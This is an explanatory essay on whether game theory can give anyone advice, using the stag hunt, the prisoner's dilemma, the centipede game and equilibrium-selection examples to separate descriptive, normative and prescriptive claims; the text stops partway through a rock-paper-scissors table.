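# Whether game theory can tell anyone what to do

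## Games, equilibria and the gap between "is" and "ought"

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded it with their 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and economists, political scientists, biologists and philosophers have used it since. Such choices differ from ordinary planning because the other people are planning too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, someone kicking a rock down a hill needs to know the rock's mass and the slope of the ground, but someone kicking a person down the hill also needs to know what that person expects and how they will react. Few people dispute the theorems about such situations. The dispute is over whether a proof about players in a model ever gives anyone outside the model a reason to act.

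### The stag hunt

Two hunters go out after a stag and lose track of each other. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare whatever the other does. Each prefers a share of a stag to a hare, and a hare to nothing. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen (2010), in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, ask both what a hunter in this position should do and what she will do. The story comes from Rousseau, and Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, treats it as a miniature of the social contract, in which people give up a safe life alone for a better but riskier one together.

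Game theorists model the story as a *game*, which lists the players, their strategies, what each player knows, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. A *payoff* is a number that represents how a player ranks an outcome. Here, a share of the stag is worth 2, a hare 1 and catching nothing 0. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the hunter whose strategies label the rows.

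| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Standard game theory does not compare payoffs between people, so a 2 for each hunter does not mean that the two are equally pleased. The hunters don't have to be selfish, either. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen state as a basic rule of method that a player's payoffs must already include anything that may affect her choice, including concern for the other player. Theorists disagree about whether a payoff represents what the player would choose, what she desires, or what she has good reason to want, and much of the argument about advice depends on this question.

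A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the other players. The best response is stag against a stag hunter (2 rather than 1) and hare against a hare hunter (1 rather than 0). A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. The table contains two, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. The other two cells are not equilibria because either hunter would gain by switching.

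In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium. His proof lets players randomise, which some games require. For example, a fugitive must cross one of three bridges while a pursuer waits at one of them. If he settled on a bridge, she would wait there, and in equilibrium both randomise over the bridges. The stag hunt has two "pure" equilibria, which involve no randomising, and a third in which each hunter in effect tosses a fair coin.

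Neither question about the hunter has an answer yet. Grüne-Yanoff remarks in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* that when a game has several equilibria, the equilibrium concept no longer gives an obvious answer to the "will" or to the "should". We can still work out how her choice depends on her beliefs. Suppose she thinks that the other will hunt stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 2 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p*, while hunting hare gives her 1 for certain. Stag is therefore the better choice only if *p* exceeds one half.

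The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs chosen. Skyrms uses 4, 3 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, which raises the threshold to three quarters, so a hunter who treats the odds as even goes for the hare. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen also write the same ranking with 100 for the shared stag, 99 for a hare and 1 for catching nothing. There the hunter needs to be about 99 per cent sure that her partner will hunt the stag. All three versions have the same order of outcomes and the same two pure equilibria. An analyst who knows only that a situation is a stag hunt can therefore list the pure equilibria and still be unable to say whether the risk is worth taking.

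Unlike the chance of rain, *p* depends on what the hunters expect of each other. The other hunter will go for the stag only if she is confident enough that the first will, but the first's confidence depends on hers, and so on. This regress would do no harm if their plan were *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Each student may know this and think that she alone knows it, but once a student says it aloud, everybody knows that everybody knows. The hunters are out of earshot, so they can't do the same. How much players must know before equilibrium play follows varies from case to case, but here the payoffs alone do not provide that knowledge. Skyrms argues that for hare hunters to become stag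 hunters, each must change her beliefs about the others, and that game theory based on rational choice, as usually conceived, does not explain how or why that would happen. Yet people do sometimes hunt stag despite the risk, as subjects did in experiments he cites.

A *solution concept* is a rule that picks out some combinations of strategies as the solution to a game. Nash equilibrium is the best known, but Nash himself called a game solvable only if the players could each take a strategy from a different equilibrium and still end up in an equilibrium. The stag hunt fails this test, because if one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets nothing. One of his examples is a small game with two pure equilibria, each better for a different player. He marks it "Unsolvable" and then adds that empirical tests show a tendency toward one of the two. That tendency is what a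 player would most want to know, but it is not part of the mathematics.

### When the other player's choice makes no difference

In the prisoner's dilemma the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can stay silent or confess and implicate the other.

| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Confesses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other suspect stays silent, a suspect gets 3 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. If the other confesses, she gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Confessing is therefore a *dominant strategy*, one that is best for a player whatever the others do, and she can choose it without predicting what the other suspect will do. Both confess and get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each if both had stayed silent. Skyrms sees this as a conflict between individual rationality and mutual benefit,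 whereas the stag hunter has to weigh mutual benefit against personal risk.

Dominance is the closest the mathematics comes to an instruction, but the instruction holds only for that payoff table. Skyrms shows how easily the table can change. Suppose that after every round there is a 0.6 chance that the same two players meet again, and that each has two strategies: always defect (the counterpart of confessing), or "trigger", which means cooperating until the other defects and then always defecting. With the payoffs he uses for a single round, two trigger players expect 7.5 each and two constant defectors expect 5 each. When the two types meet, the trigger player expects 4 and the defector 7. Trigger is now the best response to trigger, and defection to defection, so neither strategy is dominant and the dilemma has become a stag hunt. With these payoffs, trigger is the better choice only if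 the chance that the other player chooses it exceeds two thirds.

On Skyrms's reading, Hobbes objects that the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break covenants, reasons well enough but about the wrong game. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen borrow the economist Ken Binmore's distinction between modelling a situation, which means deciding what game it is, and analysing that game. Anyone who tells a suspect to confess relies on both steps, but theorems justify only the analysis.

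### Describing, idealising and helping

Besides the hunter's two questions, there is a third about how to help her. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, separate three uses of a theory of choice and give each its own test. A descriptive theory covers how people actually think and choose, and is tested against observed choices. A normative theory covers how an idealised, fully rational person should choose, and the test is whether the idealisation is acceptable. Prescriptive work tries to help actual people, with their short attention and mixed feelings, and the test is whether they decide better as a result. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that many writers use "normative" and "prescriptive" interchangeably.

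Their medical example shows how the three differ. Barbara McNeil and others asked patients, students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of 100 people who had treatment A, 10 died during it and 38 were alive after five years. Of 100 who had treatment B, none died during it and 26 were alive after five years. When the researchers gave the figures as deaths, 61 per cent preferred B, compared with 37 per cent when they gave the same figures as survivors. As description, this is a finding about how people choose. The usual normative theory does not allow this shift, because the information is the same both times. A doctor has the practical problem of how to present the figures, and showing both versions together produced answers much closer to those of the mortality version.

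In the stag hunt, counting how many hunters go for the stag is descriptive work. Normative work calculates what a perfectly consistent hunter would do given a probability *p* of 0.6 that the others will go for the stag. A prescriptive adviser might notice that a particular hunter doesn't know *p* and suggest that she bring a horn next time to signal the others.

If people rarely play equilibrium strategies, that counts against equilibrium as a description of behaviour but leaves open whether they ought to play them. A theory could also predict behaviour perfectly and be useless as advice. The prescriptive test, whether a theory helps people make better decisions, is the hardest to run. Bell and colleagues favoured expected utility (weighing the value of each outcome by its probability) as an aid to decisions, but admitted that they could cite no trial in which people trained in the method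 later did better than an untrained control group. They acknowledged having only some laboratory data that would not convince a sceptic.

### Three statements that sound alike

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (1740), David Hume complained that moral writers start with claims about what "is" or "is not" and then shift, without notice, to claims about what "ought" or "ought not" to be. He asked for an explanation of how the second kind of claim could follow from premises so different from it. Philosophers now state the *is-ought gap* as the thesis that purely factual premises do not entail a conclusion about what ought to be done, though Millgram (1997) points out in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)* that the interpretation of Hume's passage is controversial. If the thesis is right, a prescription follows from facts only when an evaluative premise, called a *bridge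 premise*, is added to them.

It is easy to slip from "is" to "ought" in game theory. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen write that solving a game by dominance assumes that players "do and should" choose the strategies that are best for them, which combines a forecast with a recommendation. Writing out the possible claims about the hunters in full helps to separate the two.

*If both hunters maximise expected payoff, and each puts the chance of the other hunting stag above one half, then both hunt stag.* This is a simple theorem, and it contains no claim about what anyone should do. It would be true even if no such hunters had ever lived, and the only way to refute it is to find an error in the arithmetic.

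*If you want the highest expected payoff, and you think the chance that the other hunter will hunt stag is above one half, hunt stag.* This is an instruction to someone with a particular aim, and a hunter who wants something else can ignore it without making a mistake. Bell and colleagues give the axioms of normative theories nearly the same form: if the decision maker believes so and so, he should do such and such. It is not obvious whether that "should" adds anything to the theorem.

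The claim "You ought to hunt stag" no longer contains an "if". Suppose the hunter's children have eaten nothing for two days and need a guaranteed hare more than a chance of venison. A game theorist can put the children into the payoffs, which works if the hunter cares about them. But the rule of method covers only what does affect her choice, not what ought to affect it and does not. If she is indifferent to her children, they do not appear in her payoffs. The theorem applies to her too, yet it would be strange to conclude that she ought to gamble with their food.

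There are three positions on what game theory can offer such a hunter. The first is that a rational player, given her preferences, ought to play the game's solution, above all its Nash equilibrium. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen trace this ambition to von Neumann and Morgenstern's search for the principles that define "rational behavior". The second is that a player should form her own probabilities about what the others will do and choose whatever has the highest expected utility, whether or not it is part of an equilibrium. This position takes up a question Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey raised in the early 1980s about why players do not simply maximise expected utility, as they would when alone. The third is that game theory contains no advice, only statements of what happens if players have certain preferences and follow them consistently. This is close to John Harsanyi's 1966 description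 of game theory as a "purely formal theory".

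## The view that equilibrium tells rational players what to do

Von Neumann and Morgenstern came closest to their principles of rational behaviour with two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each put down a coin. Ann wins 1 from Ben if both coins show the same face and loses 1 to him if they differ. If she tosses her coin instead of choosing a face, her expected payoff is 0 whatever Ben does, and no other way of playing guarantees her as much. Ben can protect himself in the same way. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to toss, so Ann can follow the equilibrium advice without any opinion about Ben.

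*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) discusses what Nash added to this beginning. Harsanyi, who shared that year's Nobel prize in economics with Nash and Reinhard Selten, remarks that two-person zero-sum games have very few real-life applications outside the military field. In most games the players' interests partly coincide, and an equilibrium strategy may guarantee nothing. In the stag hunt, for example, hunting stag is part of an equilibrium, but a hunter who does it alone catches nothing.

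In his doctoral thesis of 1950, Nash gave a reason for looking to equilibria in these games too. He set three requirements for a "rational" prediction of rational players' behaviour. It should be unique, the players should be able to deduce and use it, and knowing what to expect of the others should not lead a player to act against it. This reasoning led him to the equilibria of games that are solvable in his sense, which include every two-person zero-sum game but not the stag hunt. Nash called the interpretation "rationalistic and idealizing", and Kuhn notes that it appears in none of Nash's other publications.

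The thesis also contains a "mass-action" interpretation, in which populations of players learn from experience which strategies work well. They need not reason about the game or even know its full structure. If their average behaviour settles down, it forms an equilibrium. That may explain a pattern in a population, but it is not advice for a hunter making a single decision.

Harsanyi and Selten took the requirement of uniqueness furthest. Their book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) sets out a procedure for selecting exactly one equilibrium in every finite game. If they are right, a rational player can work out what to do and what every other rational player will do.

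### Advice that defeats itself

Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, explain why the answer should be an equilibrium by imagining an adviser who speaks to all the players at once. In a game between Ann and Ben, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a theory of rational play recommends one strategy to each player in every game. Here it recommends strategy *a* to Ann and strategy *b* to Ben.
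2. Suppose that both know the theory and that each expects the other to follow it.
3. Ann then expects Ben to play *b*. If *a* is not a best response to *b*, some other strategy pays her more.
4. A rational player chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff given her expectations, so Ann will not play *a*.
5. The theory has therefore recommended to a rational player something that a rational player who believes the theory would not do. The same reasoning applies to Ben. The theory avoids this result only if *a* and *b* are best responses to each other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium.

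If a theory recommends silence to both suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, a suspect who trusts the other to follow it can get 3 by confessing instead of 2 by staying silent, so she has a reason to disobey it. Holt and Roth also describe an "announcement test", which an equilibrium passes because no player would want to reconsider if all of them announced their strategies at the same time.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that a rational solution, if one exists, must be a Nash equilibrium. *The Logic of Rational Play in Games of Perfect Information* (Bonanno 1991) reports this as a basic tenet of the field. It rules out some theories without establishing that any remaining theory is correct. In the stag hunt, a theory that always recommends stag meets this condition, and so does a theory that always recommends hare. Holt and Roth attribute to Selten's work the view that equilibrium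 is a necessary but not sufficient condition for advice to perfectly rational players.

The argument also depends on each game having only one answer. If the correct theory allows a hunter to choose either animal, Ann cannot deduce from it what Ben will do, and step 3 fails. Nash's uniqueness requirement assumes that every game has a unique rational choice, but some games may not.

The assumption that matters most to an individual player is that the others will follow the theory. Suppose everyone has read a theory that recommends hunting stag, but Ann thinks there is only a 0.4 chance that Ben will act on it. Hunting stag gives her 2 if Ben joins her and 0 if he doesn't, while hunting hare gives her 1 either way. Her expected payoff is therefore 0.8 from stag and 1 from hare. Although she understands the theory, she does better, by her own estimate, to ignore it.

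A defender who says that Ann should not doubt a rational opponent must explain where her confidence would come from, since each hunter's confidence depends on the other's and their rationality alone does not settle it. Harsanyi held, against Kadane and Larkey, that the analysis of the game should itself supply the players' probabilities. Without some such premise, self-defeat is a problem for anyone writing a theory for all players, but it gives a single reader who doubts her opponent no reason to follow the theory's advice.

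### Agreements without a referee

One way to remove Ann's doubt is to let the players talk first. van Damme (1994), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, calls an outcome self-enforcing if no player has an incentive to deviate from it when it is recommended to them. Two hunters who agree to hunt the stag before they part would then need no court or police to hold them to their word. But Nash's theory of non-cooperative games excludes communication before play unless it has no bearing on the game, so any confidence the players gain from an agreement comes from outside the original model.

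The philosopher Mathias Risse argues that agreements can be self-enforcing without being equilibria. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen present his case with the following game, whose strategies are here called "push" and "yield".

| | Ben pushes | Ben yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann pushes** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **Ann yields** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

In both pure equilibria, one player pushes and the other yields. Suppose that Ann and Ben instead agree that both will yield. Each could get 4 rather than 3 by breaking the agreement if the other keeps it, so the agreement is not an equilibrium. But if both break it for this reason, both get 0. A player who yields is sure of at least 2, and the agreement gives her some reassurance that the other will yield too. Risse concludes that they may keep the agreement without outside enforcement.

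How good this reason is depends on how much they trust each other. If Ann thinks Ben will keep his word with probability *q*, yielding gives her an expected payoff of 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*, while pushing gives her 4*q*. Yielding is better only if *q* is below two thirds. So each has a reason to keep the agreement only while thinking that the other may well break it, and neither would have that reason if they trusted each other completely. This is a strange sort of self-enforcement, and a defender of equilibrium can reasonably deny that it is self-enforcement at all. Yet if Ann and Ben trust each other only moderately, each maximises their expected payoff by yielding, so both can choose rationally, given their beliefs, and end up outside equilibrium.

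Players may also have no good reason to trust an agreement even when it is an equilibrium. Robert Aumann made this point in 1990, and a game that Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen use for another purpose illustrates it.

| | Ben is bold | Ben is cautious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann is bold** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann is cautious** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both being bold is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both. Suppose Ann promises to be bold. If she means it, she wants Ben to be bold, since she gets 5 rather than 0. If she secretly plans to be cautious, she still wants him to be bold, since she gets 4 rather than 2. She would make the same promise either way, so Ben learns nothing from it. A promise to hunt stag is easier to believe in the stag hunt with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, because someone who plans to catch a hare gets 1 whatever the other hunter does and has no motive to mislead the other hunter.

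Equilibria that involve randomising raise a further problem, which Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1957. Ann and Ben might agree to toss their coins in matching pennies. If Ann's coin comes up heads, she has no more reason to leave it there than to turn it over, because heads and tails both give her an expected payoff of 0 when Ben tosses his.

### Imagining the other player's reasoning

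If Ann and Ben cannot talk, Ann might work out Ben's choice by imagining herself in his place. David Pearce described this in 1984 as the most sweeping argument for Nash equilibrium and perhaps the one used most often. Jacobsen's *On the Foundations of Nash Equilibrium* (1996) formalizes it. In Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen's summary, Ann imagines herself in both positions, and in each she is rational, chooses a strategy and forms a conjecture about the other player. She also assumes that Ben is like her, so she expects him to choose whatever she would choose in his position. From these assumptions Jacobsen proves that her strategy and her conjecture about Ben together form a Nash equilibrium.

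In a game with one equilibrium, this would lead Ann and Ben to the same equilibrium. In Risse's game it may not. Ann can consistently conclude that she will push and Ben will yield, and Ben can consistently conclude the reverse. Each expects an equilibrium, but they both push and get 0.

The philosopher Isaac Levi objects to an earlier step. To reproduce Ben's thinking, Ann must reproduce what Ben expects of her, which means predicting her own choice. Levi argues that nobody can deliberate about a choice and predict it at the same time, because someone who already knows what she will do has nothing left to decide. It would not help Ann to decide first and predict afterwards, because in Jacobsen's argument she needs the prediction in order to decide. Levi's thesis is open to dispute, but the problem of mismatched conjectures remains even if he is wrong. Jacobsen himself deals only with prediction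 and does not recommend strategies, so anyone who uses his result to support advice has to add something to it.

### What the players would have to know

Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, describes a tension in the standard theory. A player should treat her opponent's acts as if they were states of nature, like the weather, but also recognise that the opponent is rational in the same sense as her. Sugden asks whether this conception of rational play is coherent. Game theorists have approached this by asking what players would have to know about each other for their choices to agree with a given solution concept.

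Dominance reasoning requires the least of players, since a suspect only has to be rational and know her own strategies and payoffs. Players who know more can reason further, as in this game from Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen.

| | Ben: left | Ben: centre | Ben: right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann: top** | 3, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: middle** | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **Ann: bottom** | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 4 |

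Middle is better for Ann than top in every column, so she will not play top. If Ben knows her payoffs and knows that she is rational, he can cross top out, and left is then better for him than centre in both remaining rows. If Ann knows that Ben knows this, she can cross out centre, after which middle is better for her than bottom. If Ben knows that Ann has reasoned this far, he plays left. They arrive at middle and left, the game's equilibrium, without either having to guess. But every deletion after Ann's first requires the players to know more about what each other knows, and in a long chain even a small uncertainty may undo the result.

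In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently extended this reasoning to every level of belief. A strategy is *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief about what the other players will do, where they are expected to play only strategies that are themselves best responses to beliefs of this kind, and so on. Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, describes the rationalizable strategies as those that remain after repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones. These are the strategies players can choose if the game and everyone's rationality are common knowledge.

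In the game above, this leaves one strategy for each player. In the stag hunt it leaves both, because each strategy is a best response to itself. Two perfectly rational players who fully know the payoffs and each other's rationality may therefore hold different expectations, so that one hunts stag and gets nothing while the other catches a hare. This outcome is not an equilibrium, so common knowledge of rationality is not enough to produce one.

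In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Aumann and Adam Brandenburger gave sufficient conditions for a Nash equilibrium. Players' pure strategies form an equilibrium if each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose. When players are uncertain about the others' choices, the conditions concern their *conjectures*, the probabilities they assign to those choices. Suppose that Ann and Ben each know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture. Then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. This is because Ann knows what Ben expects and that he is rational, so she gives positive probability only to strategies of his that are best responses to his expectations. Ben does the same for her.

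This reasoning fails with three or more players, because Ann and Ben may disagree about what Carol will do, which would leave no single strategy of Carol's to put into the equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger rule this out by making two stronger assumptions, that the players' conjectures are common knowledge and that the players have a *common prior*, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen note that even Aumann, who defends the common prior, agrees that most real problems had no earlier stage at which the players knew each other's beliefs.

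| Solution concept | Knowledge that is sufficient | What it leaves open in the stag hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | Own payoffs | Both strategies |
| Repeated deletion of dominated strategies | Payoffs and rationality, one layer deeper for each round | Both strategies |
| Rationalizability | Common knowledge of payoffs and rationality | Both strategies |
| Pure Nash equilibrium | Own payoffs and the others' actual choices | Both hunt stag, or both hunt hare |
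| Mixed equilibrium, two players | Payoffs, rationality and each other's conjectures | The pure equilibria and the mixed one |
| Mixed equilibrium, three or more players | The same, plus a common prior and common knowledge of conjectures | Does not apply |

The condition for pure equilibrium is a problem for someone looking for advice, because the theorem applies only to players who already know what the others will do. A hunter who knows that the other will hunt stag doesn't need a theory of equilibrium to see that 2 is more than 1, and the theorem doesn't apply to a hunter who doesn't know and wants help.

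Experience might supply the missing knowledge. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who repeat a game, know only their own payoffs and discounting, and revise their beliefs after each round will come arbitrarily close to equilibrium. The result assumes that their initial beliefs don't rule out anything that can actually happen. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine reply that finding suitable initial beliefs involves the same kind of problem as finding an equilibrium. Even so, the result makes the case for equilibrium play stronger for regular partners than for strangers who meet once.

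### Advice for a move that should never come

When players move in turn, theorists often solve a game by *backward induction*. They start at the last move, work out what a rational player would do there, and use that answer to work out the move before it, and so on back to the first move. The centipede game is the standard test of this method. In a short version, Ann and Ben take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue.

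| Move | Who chooses | Payoffs if the player stops | What happens otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ann | Ann 1, Ben 0 | Ben chooses |
| 2 | Ben | Ann 0, Ben 2 | Ann chooses again |
| 3 | Ann | Ann 3, Ben 1 | The game ends with Ann 2, Ben 4 |

At move 3 Ann would stop, since 3 is more than 2. Ben can foresee this at move 2, so he would stop there and take 2 instead of 1. At move 1 Ann can foresee that Ben would stop, so she stops at once and takes 1 instead of 0. Both would have done better if the game had reached move 3, whatever Ann then did.

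Suppose that Ann lets the game continue and Ben has to choose. By backward induction he should stop, because a rational Ann would stop at move 3. But by the same reasoning a rational Ann would have stopped at move 1, and Ben would not be choosing. The economist Ken Binmore raised this difficulty in 1987. Ben must conclude either that Ann is rational and made a slip, which Selten called a "tremble", or that she is not rational. If she is not, she may let the game continue again at move 3. Continuing gives Ben 4 if she does and 1 if she doesn't, so it is the better choice if he thinks the chance that she will is more than one third.

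This affects Ann's first choice as well. If she thinks there is more than a one-third chance that her unexpected move will persuade Ben to continue, she should make it, because if he does continue she can stop at move 3 and take 3. A perfectly rational Ann might therefore continue at move 1, and Ben would be wrong to treat her move as a sign of irrationality. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden similarly argued in 1989 that players may start with a common belief in each other's rationality, but that this doesn't entitle them to assume the belief would survive a surprising move.

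Aumann replied in 1995 with a proof that common *knowledge* of rationality does imply the backward-induction result in games of this kind. Knowledge, unlike belief, can't be false, and people can also give up a belief. If it is common knowledge that Ann is rational, she stops at move 1, and Ben never receives the evidence that would make him doubt her. What he would do at move 2 is then a counterfactual question, and on Aumann's account the players' knowledge stays the same when they consider it. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen accept this reply and observe that versions of the objection such as Pettit and Sugden's rely on common belief.

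Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, argues that Aumann's model is not rich enough to justify actual play by what the players would believe in situations that do not arise. He argues that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's model is rich enough, since it includes the players' policies for revising their beliefs after a surprise. Stalnaker gives a case in which common knowledge of rationality does not lead to backward induction. Beckmann questions whether the beliefs in that case are plausible, and he looks for weaker assumptions than Stalnaker's that would still support the result.

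Aumann's theorem is sound, but it is of no use to Ben as advice. He needs advice only if he is at move 2, and by then the theorem's assumption has turned out to be false. Ann can use it at move 1 if she has the knowledge it assumes, including knowledge of how Ben would respond to a move she is not going to make.

Cristina Bicchieri found a way to justify backward induction while assuming much less about what the players know. Each player needs to know only what the next player to move knows. In the short game, Ben knows that Ann would stop at move 3, and Ann knows that Ben knows it, but Ben does not have to know that Ann knows this. So if he unexpectedly has to choose, he can suppose that Ann is rational but was unsure of him, and he still has a reason to stop. The advice is consistent in this version because the players know less about each other.

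### Choosing between equilibria

Even a player who accepts that she should play her part in an equilibrium may not know which one. In the game where Ann and Ben can be bold or cautious, they get 5 each if both are bold and 2 each if both are cautious. An equilibrium is *payoff dominant* over another if it gives no player less and at least one player more, so the bold equilibrium is payoff dominant over the cautious one. But a bold player gets 0 if the other is cautious.

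Harsanyi and Selten measure this danger by *risk dominance*. For each equilibrium, they take what each player would lose by switching alone and multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. A player who switches alone from bold to cautious gets 4 instead of 5, so each loss is 1 and the product is 1. A player who switches alone from cautious to bold gets 0 instead of 2, so each loss is 2 and the product is 4. Risk dominance therefore favours caution. Ann should be bold only if she thinks the chance that Ben will be bold is above two thirds.

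In the stag hunt, the result again depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, both products are 1, so neither equilibrium is risk dominant. With Skyrms's payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the product is 1 for stag and 9 for hare, so hare is risk dominant. Stag is payoff dominant in both versions.

When the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory puts payoff dominance first, since rational players might be expected to choose an equilibrium that they can all see is best for everyone. But Ann benefits from boldness only if Ben reasons the same way, and she is unsure whether he will. Harsanyi later changed his mind, and his 1995 theory relies on risk dominance instead. A player who took the first theory as the definition of rational play would therefore have had to switch from bold to cautious play in the same game when the theory changed.

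Neither criterion can decide between the pure equilibria of Risse's game. One pays 4 to Ann and 2 to Ben, the other pays 2 to Ann and 4 to Ben, and the risk products are equal. A theory that gives identical advice to players in identical positions therefore can't recommend either one. Nash proved in his thesis that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects such symmetries, and in this game's symmetric equilibrium each player yields with a probability of two thirds. Each then expects about 2.67, which is less than the 3 they would get by both yielding, and one time in nine they both push and get nothing. If one player follows the theory, the other expects the same payoff from pushing as from yielding, so a player who trusts the theory would lose nothing by ignoring it.

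Other theorists tried to reduce the number of equilibria by excluding those that depend on unreasonable behaviour. Selten ruled out equilibria that rest on empty threats, which a player would not want to carry out when the time came. In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed *forward induction*, according to which players should interpret an opponent's past moves as rational. The two approaches can give different advice. Suppose that Ann can take a safe 3 or play a game with Ben in which she gets 4 and he gets 2 if both choose the theatre, she gets 2 and he gets 4 if both choose the cinema, and each gets 0 if they choose differently. Ann expects only about 1.33 in the mixed equilibrium of that game, so she should take the 3 if she anticipates that equilibrium. By forward induction, however, Ben should reason that she would give up a sure 3 only in the hope of getting 4, and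 so he should choose the theatre. If he instead regards her entry as a mistake, he may as well randomise. As in the centipede game, Ben must decide what an unexpected move means.

Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen report that theorists kept adding such refinements without finding a proper basis for choosing between them. They conclude that when players choose once and simultaneously, the information in the game alone gives no general justification for Nash equilibrium, except in some games, such as those solvable by repeated deletion. Real players often have other information. Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that people coordinate on *focal points*, equilibria that stand out because of a name, a custom or a shared experience. Two hunters who caught a stag together last week may both expect to do so again, which gives them a better reason to hunt stag than anything in the payoff table.

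## The view that advice should rest on one's own beliefs about the other players

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argue that a player should use everything she knows about the other players to assign probabilities to what they will do, and then maximise her expected payoff. If two hunters have caught a stag together, for example, each can use that experience to judge how likely the other is to hunt stag again.

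The probabilities here are degrees of belief, which Bayesians (named after Thomas Bayes) revise as evidence comes in. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead insisted on treating probability as long-run frequency, in a passage that Kadane and Larkey put at the head of their paper. But if Ann meets an opponent only once, there is no long run of games from which to get a frequency.

Ann will also have opinions about what Ben expects her to do, what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004) quotes Kadane and Larkey's reply that she also has opinions about the phase of the moon and the next Super Bowl. In a game played once, only her opinion about Ben's move affects her expected payoff, so she can average over the rest. Suppose that in the stag hunt she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that Ben trusts her. She expects him to hunt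 stag with probability 0.9 if he does and 0.2 if he doesn't, so her overall probability that he hunts stag is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Her expected payoff is then 1.38 from stag and 1 from hare, so the advice is to hunt stag. The advice would be the same if she had reached 0.69 by counting how often Ben hunts stag.

On this view, it matters little how many players a game has or whether it is zero-sum. Repetition matters more, because Ann's move today may change Ben's opinion of her and so what he does tomorrow, which affects her payoff again.

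Levi (1998) argues in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* that, on this view, whether Ben is rational and whether he thinks Ann is rational are empirical questions, just as his aims are. It also follows that two rational players who both take the advice may end up outside every equilibrium. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Equilibrium, Common Knowledge, and Optimal Sequential Decisions*, trace a similar claim about games with successive moves to a 1983 paper by Morris DeGroot and Kadane, who still used backward induction to find the best play. They acknowledge that other theorists dispute every part of this.

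### One answer to two questions

Kadane and Larkey answer the normative question of what Ann should do with "maximise expected payoff". What Ben will do is a factual question, and Ann can get it wrong. A solution concept picks a strategy for each player, so a theorist who offers it to Ann as advice is also predicting what Ben will do. Crawford's *Strategic Thinking* (2024) describes Nash equilibrium as traditional game theory's built-in model of how people predict each other's decisions. If a theorist recommends stag to both hunters and Ann relies on this to predict Ben's choice, she is treating a statement about how he ought to play as evidence of how he will.

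In *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), Kadane and Larkey argue that the confusion between how people play and how they should play persists because researchers validate their models poorly, and that it in turn makes validation harder. A theory is hard to test as either description or advice when its defenders can switch between the two. A theorist can reply that the theory was about how people should play when subjects in an experiment depart from equilibrium, and that it described only how rational players would behave when someone loses money by following it.

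### What the equilibrium mixture protects against

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Ann has watched Ben and believes that he plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Ann plays | If Ben plays rock (0.5) | If Ben plays paper (0.25) | If Ben plays scissors (0.25) | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
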